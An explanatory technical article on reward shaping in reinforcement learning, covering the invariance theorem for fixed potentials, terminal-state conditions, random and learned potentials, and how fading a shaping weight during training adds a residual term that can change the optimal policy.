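# Time-varying reward shaping and the loss of optimal-policy invariance

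## Reward shaping and the guarantee for fixed potentials

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In many tasks, reward is rare. A robot arm stacking blocks may get one point when the last block is in place and nothing for the thousands of movements before that. Designers therefore often add a second reward for signs of progress, during training only. This practice is called reward shaping, and the added reward is called the shaping term. The task reward is the one that defines the task, and designers use it to judge the agent in the end.

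An agent trained on the sum of a task reward and a shaping term may learn to maximise the shaping term at the expense of the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this cannot happen if the shaping term is the discounted difference of a fixed function of the agent's state, because the optimal policies under the sum are then the same as under the task reward alone. The proof assumes that the function stays the same throughout training, but engineers often fade shaping terms out, phase them in, or recompute them from what the agent has learned so far. Researchers who study time-varying reward shaping examine how much of the 1999 guarantee still holds in these cases.

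### States, actions and values

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, which share the title of the paper they present, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, use a task small enough to work out by hand. Four positions stand in a row, with a goal beyond the fourth. The agent's position is its state, and its actions are to step left or right. It loses one point for each move between positions and gains 100 points for the step from the fourth position to the goal, which ends the episode (one run from start to finish). A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "always step right". This kind of task is called a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor.

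The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy's return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, the discounted sum of its rewards. With γ = 0.9, the policy of always stepping right has a return of 100 from the fourth position, −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89 from the third, 79.1 from the second, and about 70.2 from the first.

The action value Q(s, a) is the agent's expected return if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. For an agent that plays well afterwards, a step right from the third position has the value 89, and a step left has the value −1 + 0.9 × 79.1, or about 70.2. The greedy choice is the action with the highest value, here the step right. An agent that knew all the true values could always choose greedily.

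The agent starts only with estimates that the programmer filled in. Q-learning, a standard method, corrects them after each transition by moving the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. For this to work, the agent must also explore by trying actions that currently look poor. It usually does so by ε-greedy choice, taking a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise the one with the highest estimate. Random steps soon reach the goal in a row of four positions, but practically never in a row of four thousand. Until the agent has reached the goal once, its estimates reflect only the penalty for walking, and shaping is meant to give it useful feedback before then.

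### The bicycle that went in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) contains the standard example of shaping that went wrong. A Sarsa agent had to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting reward on one side of each circle and losing nothing on the other. The learning algorithm worked as intended, because under this reward circling was better than reaching the goal.

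The same problem occurs in the row of four positions if we add 3 points for every step right between positions. A step right then earns 2 points and a step left still loses 1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, that gain grows without limit, and no finite reward at the goal can match it. With γ = 0.9, the outcome depends on the goal's reward. Shuttling forever between the fourth and third positions is worth about 4.2 points to an agent starting in the fourth, so it should still take a goal worth 100 but not one worth 4. A designer who tested the bonus only with the goal worth 100 would have concluded that it was harmless.

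### The theorem and its proof

The remedy starts with a potential, a function Φ that assigns each state a number, usually a guess at how promising the state is. Potential-based shaping then adds, for a transition from state s to state s′, the term

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. Without discounting, a step right between them earns 3 extra points as before, but a step left now loses 3. An agent that steps right and then back left gets no net shaping reward and loses two points for walking.

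Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem is that for any potential whatever, the task with reward R + F has exactly the same optimal policies as the task with reward R. This property is optimal-policy invariance. The proof takes a few lines. Follow the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃ and add up the discounted shaping terms:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

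Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus, when the agent enters the state, and once with a minus, when it leaves. The sum telescopes: only the first and last potentials remain. After T steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first part shrinks to zero as T grows, and the whole shaping reward of an endless run comes to −Φ(s₀), no matter what the agent did. An action value fixes the starting state s before it considers any action a, so for every policy

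Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The offset varies between states but is the same for every action within a state. In the third position, where Φ is 6, the values 89 and 70.2 become 83 and 64.2, so stepping right is still better by 18.8. The argument holds for any policy, so the ranking of all policies stays the same and, as Klassen points out, near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian et al., 2020) calls Φ(s) the bias term. If the potential also depended on the action, the bias would differ between actions in the same state, and the agent would have to add it back before choosing an action.

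Klassen's slides derive the same identity another way, from the Bellman equation. This equation sets the optimal value of an action equal to the expected reward plus γ times the best action value in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the expectation, gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q − Φ in place of Q.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a survey of shaping that changes during training, points out that single steps of a loop can earn shaping reward, but the telescoping prevents any policy from gaining by looping. This corrects an explanation often given for the theorem, that a loop earns no shaping reward. With discounting, even the rewards over a complete loop need not sum to zero. Take γ = 0.9 and let the agent go from the third position to the fourth and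 back. It earns 0.9 × 9 − 6 = 2.1 and then, discounted by one step, 0.9 × (0.9 × 6 − 9) = −3.24, a loss of 1.14. But the loop also delays the remaining shaping reward by two steps, which changes its discounted value from −6 to −4.86, so the total is −6 with or without the loop. If the potentials were negative, the loop would earn a positive shaping reward and the later steps would cancel it.

The theorem places no restriction on which potential to use. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, because every optimal action then has a shaped value of zero and every other action has a negative one. Designers don't know these values in advance, so they approximate them. For a grid in which a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, Ng, Harada and Russell used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Since each step has a reward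 of −1, this is roughly the expected total reward on the way to the goal. They report that potentials of this kind substantially reduced learning time.

### What the converse means

The 1999 paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor, any transformation outside the potential-based form may produce suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process). Every other shaping term therefore misleads the agent in some environment, but the same term can be harmless in many others, as the bonus of 3 points is in the corridor with the large prize. Bahrpeyma similarly writes that no other form is safe for all possible transition dynamics, but that further assumptions can allow broader classes of safe terms.

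According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus proved the positive half of the theorem in 1975, and Jenner and colleagues derived a similar converse in 2022 from weaker assumptions about the transitions. Both Porteus's result and the 1999 paper cover only potentials that do not change over time.

A designer can know that a potential-based term preserves the optimal policy without knowing anything about the environment. Showing the same for any other term requires facts about the particular environment, and designers usually use an agent that learns by trial and error because nobody has those facts in a convenient form.

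### Where an episode ends

The proof above assumed that the run never ends, but most training runs do end. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) showed that when an episode stops after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains in the sum. The starting potential is the same for all policies, but the final state s_N depends on the agent's actions, so this term can change which policy is best.

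His example has two goals. The first gives no task reward and has a potential of 1000, while the second gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent is in a state of potential 0 and can step to either goal. With γ = 0.9, the shaped reward is 900 for the first goal and 109 for the second. The agent wrongly prefers the first goal whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

This is consistent with the 1999 theorem. In the endless version of the task, the agent stays in the final state and keeps receiving a shaping reward of γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N) at each step. The discounted sum of these rewards is −Φ(s_N), which cancels the leftover. Ordinary training software ends the episode on arrival, so the agent never receives these rewards.

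Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward of the last transition to zero, but he withdrew the idea in 2017 because the same imbalance can occur in the states just before the goals. Setting the potential of the final state to zero does work. The last transition then has a shaping reward of −Φ(s_{N−1}), which cancels the potential the agent had built up, so the total for the episode is again −Φ(s₀). In the example, neither goal now brings any shaping reward, and the agent compares 0 with 100.

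The condition applies to any state in which an episode ends, including one ended by a time limit. If the agent passes through the same state in another episode without stopping, the state can keep its usual potential there. Klassen's slides violate the condition by assigning the goal a potential of 9, but this doesn't change the optimal policy because there is one goal and no discounting, so every policy that finishes collects the same 9 points. With discounting, the amount would depend on how soon the agent reached the goal.

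### Learning speed

The guarantee that shaping preserves optimal policies does not determine how fast an agent finds one. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state changes learning speed, although it does not affect the guarantee, because the agent compares its first shaped rewards with its initial estimates. On a 25-by-25 grid with the ideal potential, runs whose action values started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps, while runs that started at zero converged fast. Adding a suitable constant to the potential can have the same effect as choosing a better starting value.

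### Three clocks

Timing hardly matters when the potential is fixed. Once the shaping term itself changes, three different counts of time matter, and confusing them leads to errors in arguments about shaping.

- The step within an episode. Telescoping runs on this clock. The cancellation needs the potential that the agent loses on leaving a state to be the one it gained on entering.
- The episode. Each one starts a new sum with its own first potential, and the zero potential applies at its end.
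- The update, which may be a correction of the agent's estimates or a revision of the shaping rule. Bahrpeyma counts revisions of the rule separately from steps in the environment, and notes that the two counts coincide only if the rule changes at every step.

Suppose episodes last 300 steps and a designer revises the potential every 10,000 steps. The first 33 episodes each run under one potential, but the first revision falls after step 100 of the 34th. The agent then enters a state under the old potential and leaves it under the new one, so that state's two potential terms no longer cancel unless the designer computes the reward carefully. If the designer waited until the episode ended, the shaping terms would telescope within every episode. The agent's value estimates would still contain the old offset −Φ(s), and it would have to learn the new one.

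Many agents also learn from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. An update can then use a shaping reward computed under a potential that was replaced long ago.

### Three claims under one name

Authors use "invariance" for claims of quite different strength. The 1999 theorem establishes that the shaped task has the same optimal policies as the original at every point in training, so an agent that solved the shaped task perfectly at any point would also have solved the original.

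A weaker guarantee is that the optimal policy is unchanged once the shaping reward has fallen to zero. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes et al., 2025) describes an algorithm by Behboudian and colleagues that shrinks the shaping rewards to guarantee invariance by the end of training. Any bonus, including the one in the bicycle example, can meet this standard if it is reduced to zero, because the agent is then training on the original task. Until then, the agent may spend most of its training on a task with a different optimal policy.

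The third claim, which matters most to whoever deploys the agent, is that the agent actually learns the policy it would have learned without shaping, or one equally good. Neither of the other two claims guarantees this. For Q-learning with a separate table entry for every state and action, Grześ recalls that the estimates converge to the optimal values from any starting point, provided that the learning rate falls suitably and the agent keeps trying every action. With unlimited training, the effects of earlier shaping on the table therefore disappear. The invariance theorems give no such assurance for a neural network trained on a finite budget. Müller and Kudenko's runs that failed to converge used a fixed potential, the best one possible. The shaped task had the right optimal policy throughout, but the agent had still not settled on it after 100,000 steps.

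## A random potential that never settles

Programmers were changing potentials during training before anyone had proved that this was safe. A good potential is hard to write by hand, so they let the program compute one and revise it while the agent learned. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) reviewed the existing methods in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. Most ensured that the potential converged before the agent did, probably because Laud had argued in a 2004 doctoral thesis that an agent cannot converge until its reward function has. One exception was Grześ and Kudenko's plan-based shaping (2008), which did not guarantee that the potential would ever converge, but the agent still found an optimal policy.

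Devlin and Kudenko explained this with a short proof. They then tested the proof on a potential that could not settle because the program drew it at random at every step.

### The paired form

Let Φ_k(s) be the potential of state s at step k. If the agent enters s at step k and moves on to s′ at step k + 1, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s).

In the paired form, the agent gains a state's potential on arrival and loses the same amount on leaving, even if the state's potential has changed in the meantime. A program only has to store the last potential it used.

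The proof follows any one sequence of states and actions. Without shaping, its return is U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Shaping adds a pair of potentials to every reward, so the new return is

U_shaped = Σ γʲrⱼ + Σ γʲ⁺¹Φ_{j+1}(s_{j+1}) − Σ γʲΦ_j(s_j),

with each sum running from j = 0. The first sum is U. The other two telescope as they do for a fixed potential, because from s₁ onwards every potential occurs in both, with the same discount and the same time index. Only the potential of s₀ is left:

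U_shaped = U − Φ₀(s₀).

To get from returns to action values, Devlin and Kudenko average over all the sequences that can follow action a in state s. Each of them loses the same amount, which gives

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ_k(s),

where k is the current step. The potential Φ_k(s) was settled when the agent arrived, before it chose an action, so it can't favour one action over another.

Suppose the agent passes through four states whose potentials on arrival happen to be 12, 40, 7 and 20, with γ = 0.9. The three steps give shaping rewards of 24, −33.7 and 11. Their discounted sum is 24 − 30.33 + 8.91 = 2.58, which equals 0.729 × 20 − 12 because the 40 and the 7 cancel.

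They would not drop out if the program used the newest potential for both states. If the second state's potential fell from 40 to 10 while the agent was in it, the agent would gain 40 on arrival and lose only 10 on leaving. In general, this version leaves a residual term of Φ_k(s) − Φ_{k+1}(s) at every step, and an agent can gain extra reward by visiting states whose potential is about to fall.

Bahrpeyma adds some conditions that the published proof leaves unstated. As with a fixed potential, the discount factor must be below 1 and the potentials must stay within fixed bounds. If a potential grew by 20 per cent at every step, the last term of the sum would grow instead of vanishing, even with a discount factor of 0.9. The program must also have each potential's value when it uses it. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, point out that the proof omits tasks divided into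 episodes. In those tasks, the final potential must again be zero, or at least independent of the agent's actions.

### The maze

The first experiment used a grid maze in which the shortest route to the goal takes 41 steps. The agent lost 1 point per step and gained 100 at the goal, and the program reset any episode that reached 1,000 steps. Devlin and Kudenko compared three Q-learning agents:

- an agent without shaping;
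- an agent for which the program drew a new potential between 0 and 50 each time it entered a state;
- an agent for which the program drew the potential from between 0 and the state's distance to the goal, so that states far from the goal tended to have higher potentials and the shaping pulled the wrong way.

The learning rate was 0.05 and there was no discounting. The probability of a random action started at 0.4 and fell to zero over the first 500 episodes. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and Devlin and Kudenko repeated the experiment 100 times.

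All three kinds of agent learned the 41-step route. The shaped agents took longer to learn it, and those with potentials between 0 and 50 took longest. Devlin and Kudenko describe this as the first published example of an agent converging under a shaping reward known not to converge. The noise was large compared with the task reward. With potentials between 0 and 50, the shaping reward for a single step had a standard deviation of about 20 points, while the penalty for each step was 1.

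They attribute the ranking of the two shaped agents to the information in their potentials. The uniform potential contains none, whereas the biased one tends to encourage moving away from the goal, which is correct in some parts of the maze. The amount of noise may also have contributed, since the biased potentials span only a few points close to the goal, while the uniform ones span 50 everywhere. The experiment did not separate the two explanations.

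Each state's potential in this maze changes randomly, but its average stays constant at 25 in the uniform case and at half the distance to the goal in the biased case. Q-learning averages over many updates, so the agent learns roughly what it would have learned from a fixed potential equal to that average, with a lot of noise added. The maze is therefore a hard test of learning under noise, but it doesn't test potentials that rise or fall during training, as scheduled or learned potentials do.

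The discounted proof doesn't strictly apply to this maze either, because γ was 1 and episodes ended. The rule also applied at the goal, where an agent with uniform potentials collected another 25 points on average. This did no harm because there was only one goal, as in the row of four positions.

### Two agents

When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. The usual replacement for an optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The proof also applies to Nash equilibria, because shaping in the paired form lowers the value of all of an agent's actions in a state by the same amount, so its best reply to the others stays the same.

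Devlin and Kudenko's second experiment used a coordination game by Boutilier in which two agents each choose between actions a and b. The first agent's opening choice leads either to a safe branch worth 5 points or to a state where both agents must choose again. There they gain 10 points if they choose the same action and lose 10 if they choose differently. The three kinds of equilibrium are the safe branch, both choosing a, and both choosing b. A mismatch is not an equilibrium because the first agent would do better to take the safe branch.

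Each agent had its own random potentials. In one version they again lay between 0 and 50. In the other, the state after a mismatch had a potential between 35 and 50, and every other state had one between 0 and 15. With γ = 0.99, a mismatch in this second version gives an immediate 24.6 points on average, including the penalty of 10, while a match gives 9.9. But shaping subtracts the high potential when the agents leave the mismatch state, so over the two steps a match earns 20 points more than a mismatch, just as it does without shaping.

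The agents trained for 500 episodes in each of 100 repetitions. Every pair settled on a stable joint policy by episode 250. Pairs without shaping learned the 10-point outcome less than ten per cent of the time. Pairs with either kind of shaping learned it more often, and no pair settled on the mismatch.

Random shaping improved the final result, although it contained no useful information and in one version was misleading. It changed what the agents tried early on, and therefore which equilibrium they reached. The theorem guarantees only that the set of equilibria stays the same, so shaping could also move a pair from the 10-point outcome to the safe branch.

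### Outdated stored values

Wiewiora proved in 2003 that shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to a particular choice of starting values. Suppose one Q-learning agent starts with a table of zeros and receives the shaping reward, while a second receives no shaping but starts each entry for state s at Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, the second agent's entries always exceed the first agent's by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so both agents have the same greedy action and behave alike under ε-greedy choice.

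Devlin and Kudenko showed that this equivalence fails once the potential changes. It breaks at the first transition into a state s′ whose potential is no longer the original one. The shaped agent's update contains the new potential of s′, while the other agent's table still contains the old one. With learning rate α, the difference between the two tables becomes

Φ(s) − αγ × (new potential of s′ − old potential of s′)

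for the action just taken, and stays at Φ(s) for every other action in that state. In the maze, where α was 0.05 and γ was 1, a change of 40 points in the next state's potential shifts one entry by 2 points. A step in the wrong direction and back also costs 2 points, so a single update can cancel the advantage of the right action. No starting table can reproduce this, because it would have to contain changes that have not happened yet. Resetting the table at every change would throw away what the agent had learned.

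The agent can therefore rank two actions in the wrong order. Devlin and Kudenko say this is temporary for a single agent if the usual conditions for Q-learning hold, including unlimited exploration. In practice, agents often stop exploring long before their estimates have caught up, and the wrong order can then become permanent.

Suppose a state has two actions with true values of 1.0 and 0.8, and a potential of 5. A well-trained agent has stored the shaped values, −4 and −4.2. The potential of this state then falls to 0, so the correct entries become 1.0 and 0.8. In its last random choices, the agent happens to try only the worse action, often enough for that entry to rise to 0.8, while the entry for the better action stays at −4. Once the agent stops exploring and acts greedily, it will choose the worse action forever, because its estimate for that action is correct and nothing it experiences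 leads it to try the other one. The error is only in the agent's table, and the shaped task still has the right optimal policy, as the theorem requires.

Continued exploration would repair it, but slowly. With a learning rate of 0.05, the agent has to take the better action 63 times before that entry rises from −4 to above 0.8. If it acts at random one time in ten, it picks the better of the two actions on 5 per cent of its visits, so repair takes about 1,260 visits to this state.

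A rising potential does less damage. If the potential had gone from 0 to 5, both stored values would have been too high. The agent would have tried the better action, lowered its stored value, switched to the other action, lowered that value too, and kept switching until both were about right. This correction depends on the stored values being too high, because a greedy agent avoids actions whose stored values are too low.

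The maze agents also stopped exploring, after 500 episodes, but did not get stuck. Their potentials had constant averages, so a state's entries never all became too low at once. Bahrpeyma points out that neural networks add a further difficulty, because a changing reward gives them a moving target to fit.

### What the potential may depend on

Devlin and Kudenko write the potential as a function of state and time, but the programs they wanted to justify computed it from the agent's experience. In a single-author preprint, Bahrpeyma distinguishes five cases and presents them as an interpretation, not as part of the 2012 theorem.

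| The potential depends on | Example | What remains guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | A schedule fixed before training | The original optimal policies, once the state includes the time |
| A Markov statistic, whose next value depends only on its present one and the current step | A summary of visit counts | The same, once the state includes the statistic |
| The learner's own parameters | Its value estimates or its current policy | A statement about agent and environment together, which does not carry over to the original task |
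| The full history | Every state visited so far | A statement about histories |
| Later information | A potential refitted on newer data and used for only half of an old pair | Nothing, because the two halves no longer match |

The last case can arise when a program recomputes stored rewards.

Bahrpeyma treats the learner's own parameters more strictly than an earlier paper does. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) lets the potential depend on any variables, including everything that happened earlier in training. For an episode that ends at step N, the discounted shaping rewards from step t onwards add up to γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t. If the expected value of this sum does not depend on the action at step t, the optimal policies are unchanged.

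Forbes and colleagues are right about the algebra. The intermediate potentials cancel whatever their source, as long as the program uses each value once on arrival and once on departure. Bahrpeyma's caution makes more sense as a point about learning. The standard convergence proof for Q-learning assumes that the rewards for a given transition always follow the same distribution. A potential computed from the agent's estimates changes the reward for that transition as the agent learns, so a table with one entry per state and action has no fixed target. A potential that follows a schedule causes the same problem, but adding the time to the state fixes it. Adding all the parameters of a neural network to the state would make the problem well defined in theory but far too large to learn.

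The difference affects current methods. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites the 2012 theorem to explain why its potential can keep improving throughout training without biasing the agent towards worse policies. It also requires a potential of zero in every terminal state. If the program pairs the potentials correctly, the theorem supports this as a claim about which policies are optimal. However, an improving potential drifts, unlike the random potentials in the maze.

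A potential that depends on the full history can still change the optimal policy if it isn't zero when an episode ends. In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) asked people to name subgoals for a task and set the potential to a constant η times the number of subgoals the agent had reached. Their proof repeats the 2012 argument with histories in place of times, and like the original it sums rewards over an endless run. Their pseudocode applies the same formula on the last step of an episode, so an episode of N steps adds γᴺη to the return for every subgoal reached. If the agent could get to the goal faster by skipping a subgoal, a large enough η would give the slower route a higher return. Setting the final potential to zero would remove this incentive.

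Lidayan and colleagues show that the leftover can also become harmless without that correction, when a potential that depends on the whole training history never falls and has an upper limit. The increases in such a potential must eventually become tiny. From then on, the leftover can give one policy only a tiny advantage over another, and the best policy under shaping is nearly the best for the task. For example, the potential could be the number of different rooms a robot has entered since training began, in a building with 50 rooms. While some rooms are unseen, an episode that finds a new one ends with a higher potential, so the robot may gain more from searching than from doing its task. Once it has seen them all, every episode ends with a potential of 50. The theorem does not limit how long this takes.

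### Whether the potential must converge

The older belief has reappeared in a different form. *A Variance Minimization Approach to Temporal-Difference Learning* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) states that the 2012 result requires the potential to converge, because otherwise the action values under shaping may not converge.

They are right that the values never converge. If the potential of the state with the two actions worth 1.0 and 0.8 alternates forever between 0 and 5, the shaped values are 1.0 and 0.8 when the potential is 0, and −4 and −4.2 when it is 5. But the better action is always ahead by 0.2. A greedy agent's choice depends only on the ranking, so its policy can settle while the values keep changing. The theorem therefore doesn't require a convergent potential, and the maze agents learned the shortest route without one.

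A potential that settles helps the learner because it leaves time to correct outdated entries, but only if the agent is still exploring when the potential stops changing. In the example above, where the potential falls once and never changes again, an agent that had already stopped exploring would keep the wrong order.

Chen and colleagues do need convergence for their own algorithm, for a reason they do not give. Ordinary temporal-difference learning, which includes Q-learning, corrects each estimate in proportion to its error. Their version first subtracts a running average of recent errors, ω. They interpret this as shaping with a potential that is the same in every state. If ω is constant, subtracting it from each reward corresponds to a potential of ω/(1 − γ) everywhere. When ω changes, they use its current value for both terms of the difference, so the shaping is not in the paired form.

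The paired form would differ from theirs by γ/(1 − γ) times the change in ω at each step, or 99 times the change when γ = 0.99. Since ω is an average of the agent's own errors, this difference depends on what the agent does, and the 2012 proof does not cover it. The difference goes to zero as ω settles, and Chen and colleagues prove that ω does settle when the estimates are linear in the features of a state and the learning rates decrease suitably.

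## A potential-based reward multiplied by a falling weight

Many designers keep the potential fixed and multiply the shaping term by a weight w, which they lower during training so that the agent gets guidance at the start and trains on the task reward alone at the end. *PhysEDA* (Yang, 2026) does this with a program that places decoupling capacitors, which steady the supply voltage on a chip. The simulator scores a layout only after the program has placed the last capacitor, so Yang adds a potential that is high when the capacitors are close to the port where the simulator measures the result and are not crowded together. The weight falls from 1 to 0 along a cosine curve over the training run, because a strong shaping term can dominate the task reward and slow learning.

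Yang writes that the invariance theorem "holds for any β", where β is the weight. This is correct if the weight is constant, because a constant multiple of a potential is also a potential, so Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem covers it. But if the weight changes during an episode, the agent enters a state under one potential and leaves it under another, so the term added on entering no longer cancels the term subtracted on leaving.

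### The residual term

Let w_k be the weight at step k. The obvious program computes the shaping reward as w_k[γΦ(s_{k+1}) − Φ(s_k)], with the same weight on both potentials. Over the first two steps, the discounted total is

w₀[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γw₁[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)].

The state s₁ adds γw₀Φ(s₁) when the agent arrives and subtracts γw₁Φ(s₁) when it leaves, so γ(w₀ − w₁)Φ(s₁) is left over. Every later state leaves a similar remainder. For an episode of T steps, the shaping rewards add up to

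−w₀Φ(s₀) + Σ γᵏ(w_{k−1} − w_k)Φ(s_k) + γᵀw_{T−1}Φ(s_T),

where the sum runs from k = 1 to T − 1.

The starting term is the same for every policy. The boundary term at the end is zero if the terminal potential is zero, and in an endless task it vanishes as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials and weights are bounded. The sum in the middle is the residual term, which depends on which states the agent visits and when. If potentials are positive, the agent gets extra reward for being in high-potential states while the weight is falling and loses reward for being there while it is rising.

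The same result follows from comparing this reward with the paired form, γw_{k+1}Φ(s_{k+1}) − w_kΦ(s_k). The two differ at each step by γ(w_k − w_{k+1})Φ(s_{k+1}). Multiplying the potential-based reward by a falling weight therefore gives the agent a shaping reward that preserves the optimal policy, plus a bonus for reaching high-potential states that is larger when the weight falls faster.

Without discounting, this bonus cannot exceed the highest potential if the weight falls from 1 to 0 within one episode. The residual term is then the average potential of the states the agent occupied during the fade, with each state weighted by how far the weight fell there. Unlike Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist, the agent therefore cannot keep collecting the bonus forever. In the row of four positions from the first section, the highest potential is 9. An agent in the fourth position that steps back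 once before taking the goal worth 100 loses 20.9 points of task return, so no falling schedule can make the detour worthwhile. Delaying can become worthwhile when potentials are large compared with what the agent loses by it.

The residual term can also be much larger than the boundary term of an episode that runs out of time. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyses navigation tasks with a limit of 324 steps and a discount factor of 0.99. With a fixed potential, the boundary term can change the difference between two policies' returns by at most 2γ³²⁴ times the largest potential, which is about 8 per cent of that potential. The residual term is not limited in this way, because the agent starts to collect it in the first few steps, when discounting has little effect.

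### Finish or wait

An invented example with one decision shows how the residual term can reverse a preference. The agent is in a state with a potential of 10, and γ is 0.9. It can finish for a task reward of 1, which ends the episode in a state with a potential of 0, or wait one step in the same state and then finish. Waiting brings no task reward, so the agent should finish at once.

| | Finish at once | Wait one step, then finish |
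|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 1 | 0.9 |
| Weight fixed at 1 | −9 | −9.1 |
| Weight falls from 1 to 0.8, same weight on both potentials | −9 | −7.3 |
| Weight falls from 1 to 0.8, paired form | −9 | −9.1 |

With a fixed weight of 1, finishing immediately gives a return of 1 − 10 = −9. Waiting one step and then finishing gives (0.9 × 10 − 10) + 0.9 × (1 − 10) = −1 − 8.1 = −9.1. Finishing immediately is better by 0.1, the same margin as without shaping.

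If the weight drops to 0.8 while the agent waits, finishing afterwards subtracts 8 points of shaping reward instead of 10. The return from waiting is then −1 + 0.9 × (1 − 8) = −7.3, which is 1.7 more than the return from finishing immediately. The residual term is 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8, far more than the 0.1 lost by delaying. In the paired form, the shaping reward for waiting is 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 10 = −2.8. This larger loss cancels the later saving, so the total is −9.1 again.

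Waiting is better if 0.9 × 10 × (fall in the weight) exceeds 0.1, which means the weight must fall by more than 1/90, or about 0.011, per step. A linear fade from 1 to 0 over 100 steps lowers the weight by 0.01 per step, which is too little to make waiting better in this example. A fade over 80 steps lowers it by 0.0125 per step, which makes waiting the better choice.

The comparison is the same at every step of a linear fade, so if waiting is better than finishing at one step, it is also better at the next. Under the 80-step fade, an agent that starts with the weight at 1 maximizes its shaped return by waiting until the weight reaches zero and then finishing. Compared with finishing at once, this raises its shaped return by only 0.125, to about −8.875, but lowers its task return from 1 to 0.9⁸⁰, or about 0.0002.

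For a finishing reward R, the weight can fall by at most (1 − γ)R/(γΦ) per step without changing the optimal policy. If the potential Φ equals the state's true value, as it ideally would, R and Φ cancel and the fade needs at least γ/(1 − γ) steps, which is 9 steps for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99. In the example, the potential is ten times the true value, so the fade must be ten times as long. Overestimating a state's potential doesn't change the optimal policy under a constant weight, but it makes a falling weight more likely to change it.

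The shape of the schedule also matters. Yang chose a cosine curve over a straight line to avoid an abrupt end to the fade. A cosine curve is flat at both ends, but in the middle it falls about 1.57 times as fast as a straight line over the same number of steps. If the weight in the example followed a cosine curve over 100 steps, it would fall by 0.0157 a step at the midpoint, and the agent would gain by waiting then. The fade would have to last about 142 steps to be harmless throughout.

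A rising weight can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the reward for finishing is 1 now and 2 after one wait. Without shaping, waiting is better because it returns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 rather than 1. If the weight rises from 0.8 to 1 during the wait, finishing at once returns 1 − 8 = −7, while waiting returns −0.8 + 0.9 × (2 − 10) = −8. An agent that maximizes the shaped return will therefore finish too early.

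### Adding a constant to the potential

Adding the same number to the potential of every non-terminal state doesn't affect which policy is best when the weight is constant, but it can when the weight changes. If we subtract 10 from the potential in the example, the state's potential becomes 0 and the residual term disappears. If we subtract 20, the potential becomes −10, and a fall in the weight from 1 to 0.8 makes waiting worse by 1.9 points instead of better by 1.7.

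Adding a constant c to the potential adds c × γᵏ(w_{k−1} − w_k) to the residual term for each step k at which the episode is still running. In an endless task, these additions have the same total for every policy, so the constant again makes no difference. It matters when the agent can influence how long the episode lasts.

Designers sometimes add large constants on purpose. Müller and Kudenko add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, which raises the reward of every ordinary step by b. They choose b to match the first rewards to the agent's initial estimates. If each step has a reward of −1, γ is 0.99 and the estimates start at zero, their formula gives b = 1 and a constant of −100. Their analysis assumes that the potential then stays fixed. If a designer also lowered the weight by 0.01 a step, the agent would lose an extra 0.99 points for each further step, which nearly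 doubles the step penalty.

An extra penalty for time can do harm even in a task where the agent ought to hurry, because it makes any quick way of ending the episode more attractive. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* considers mazes in which lava kills the agent. With a fixed potential, an episode that ends in lava has the same total shaping reward as one that ends at the goal, so shaping never makes lava the optimal choice. A falling weight makes these totals differ because the longer episode contains more of the residual term.

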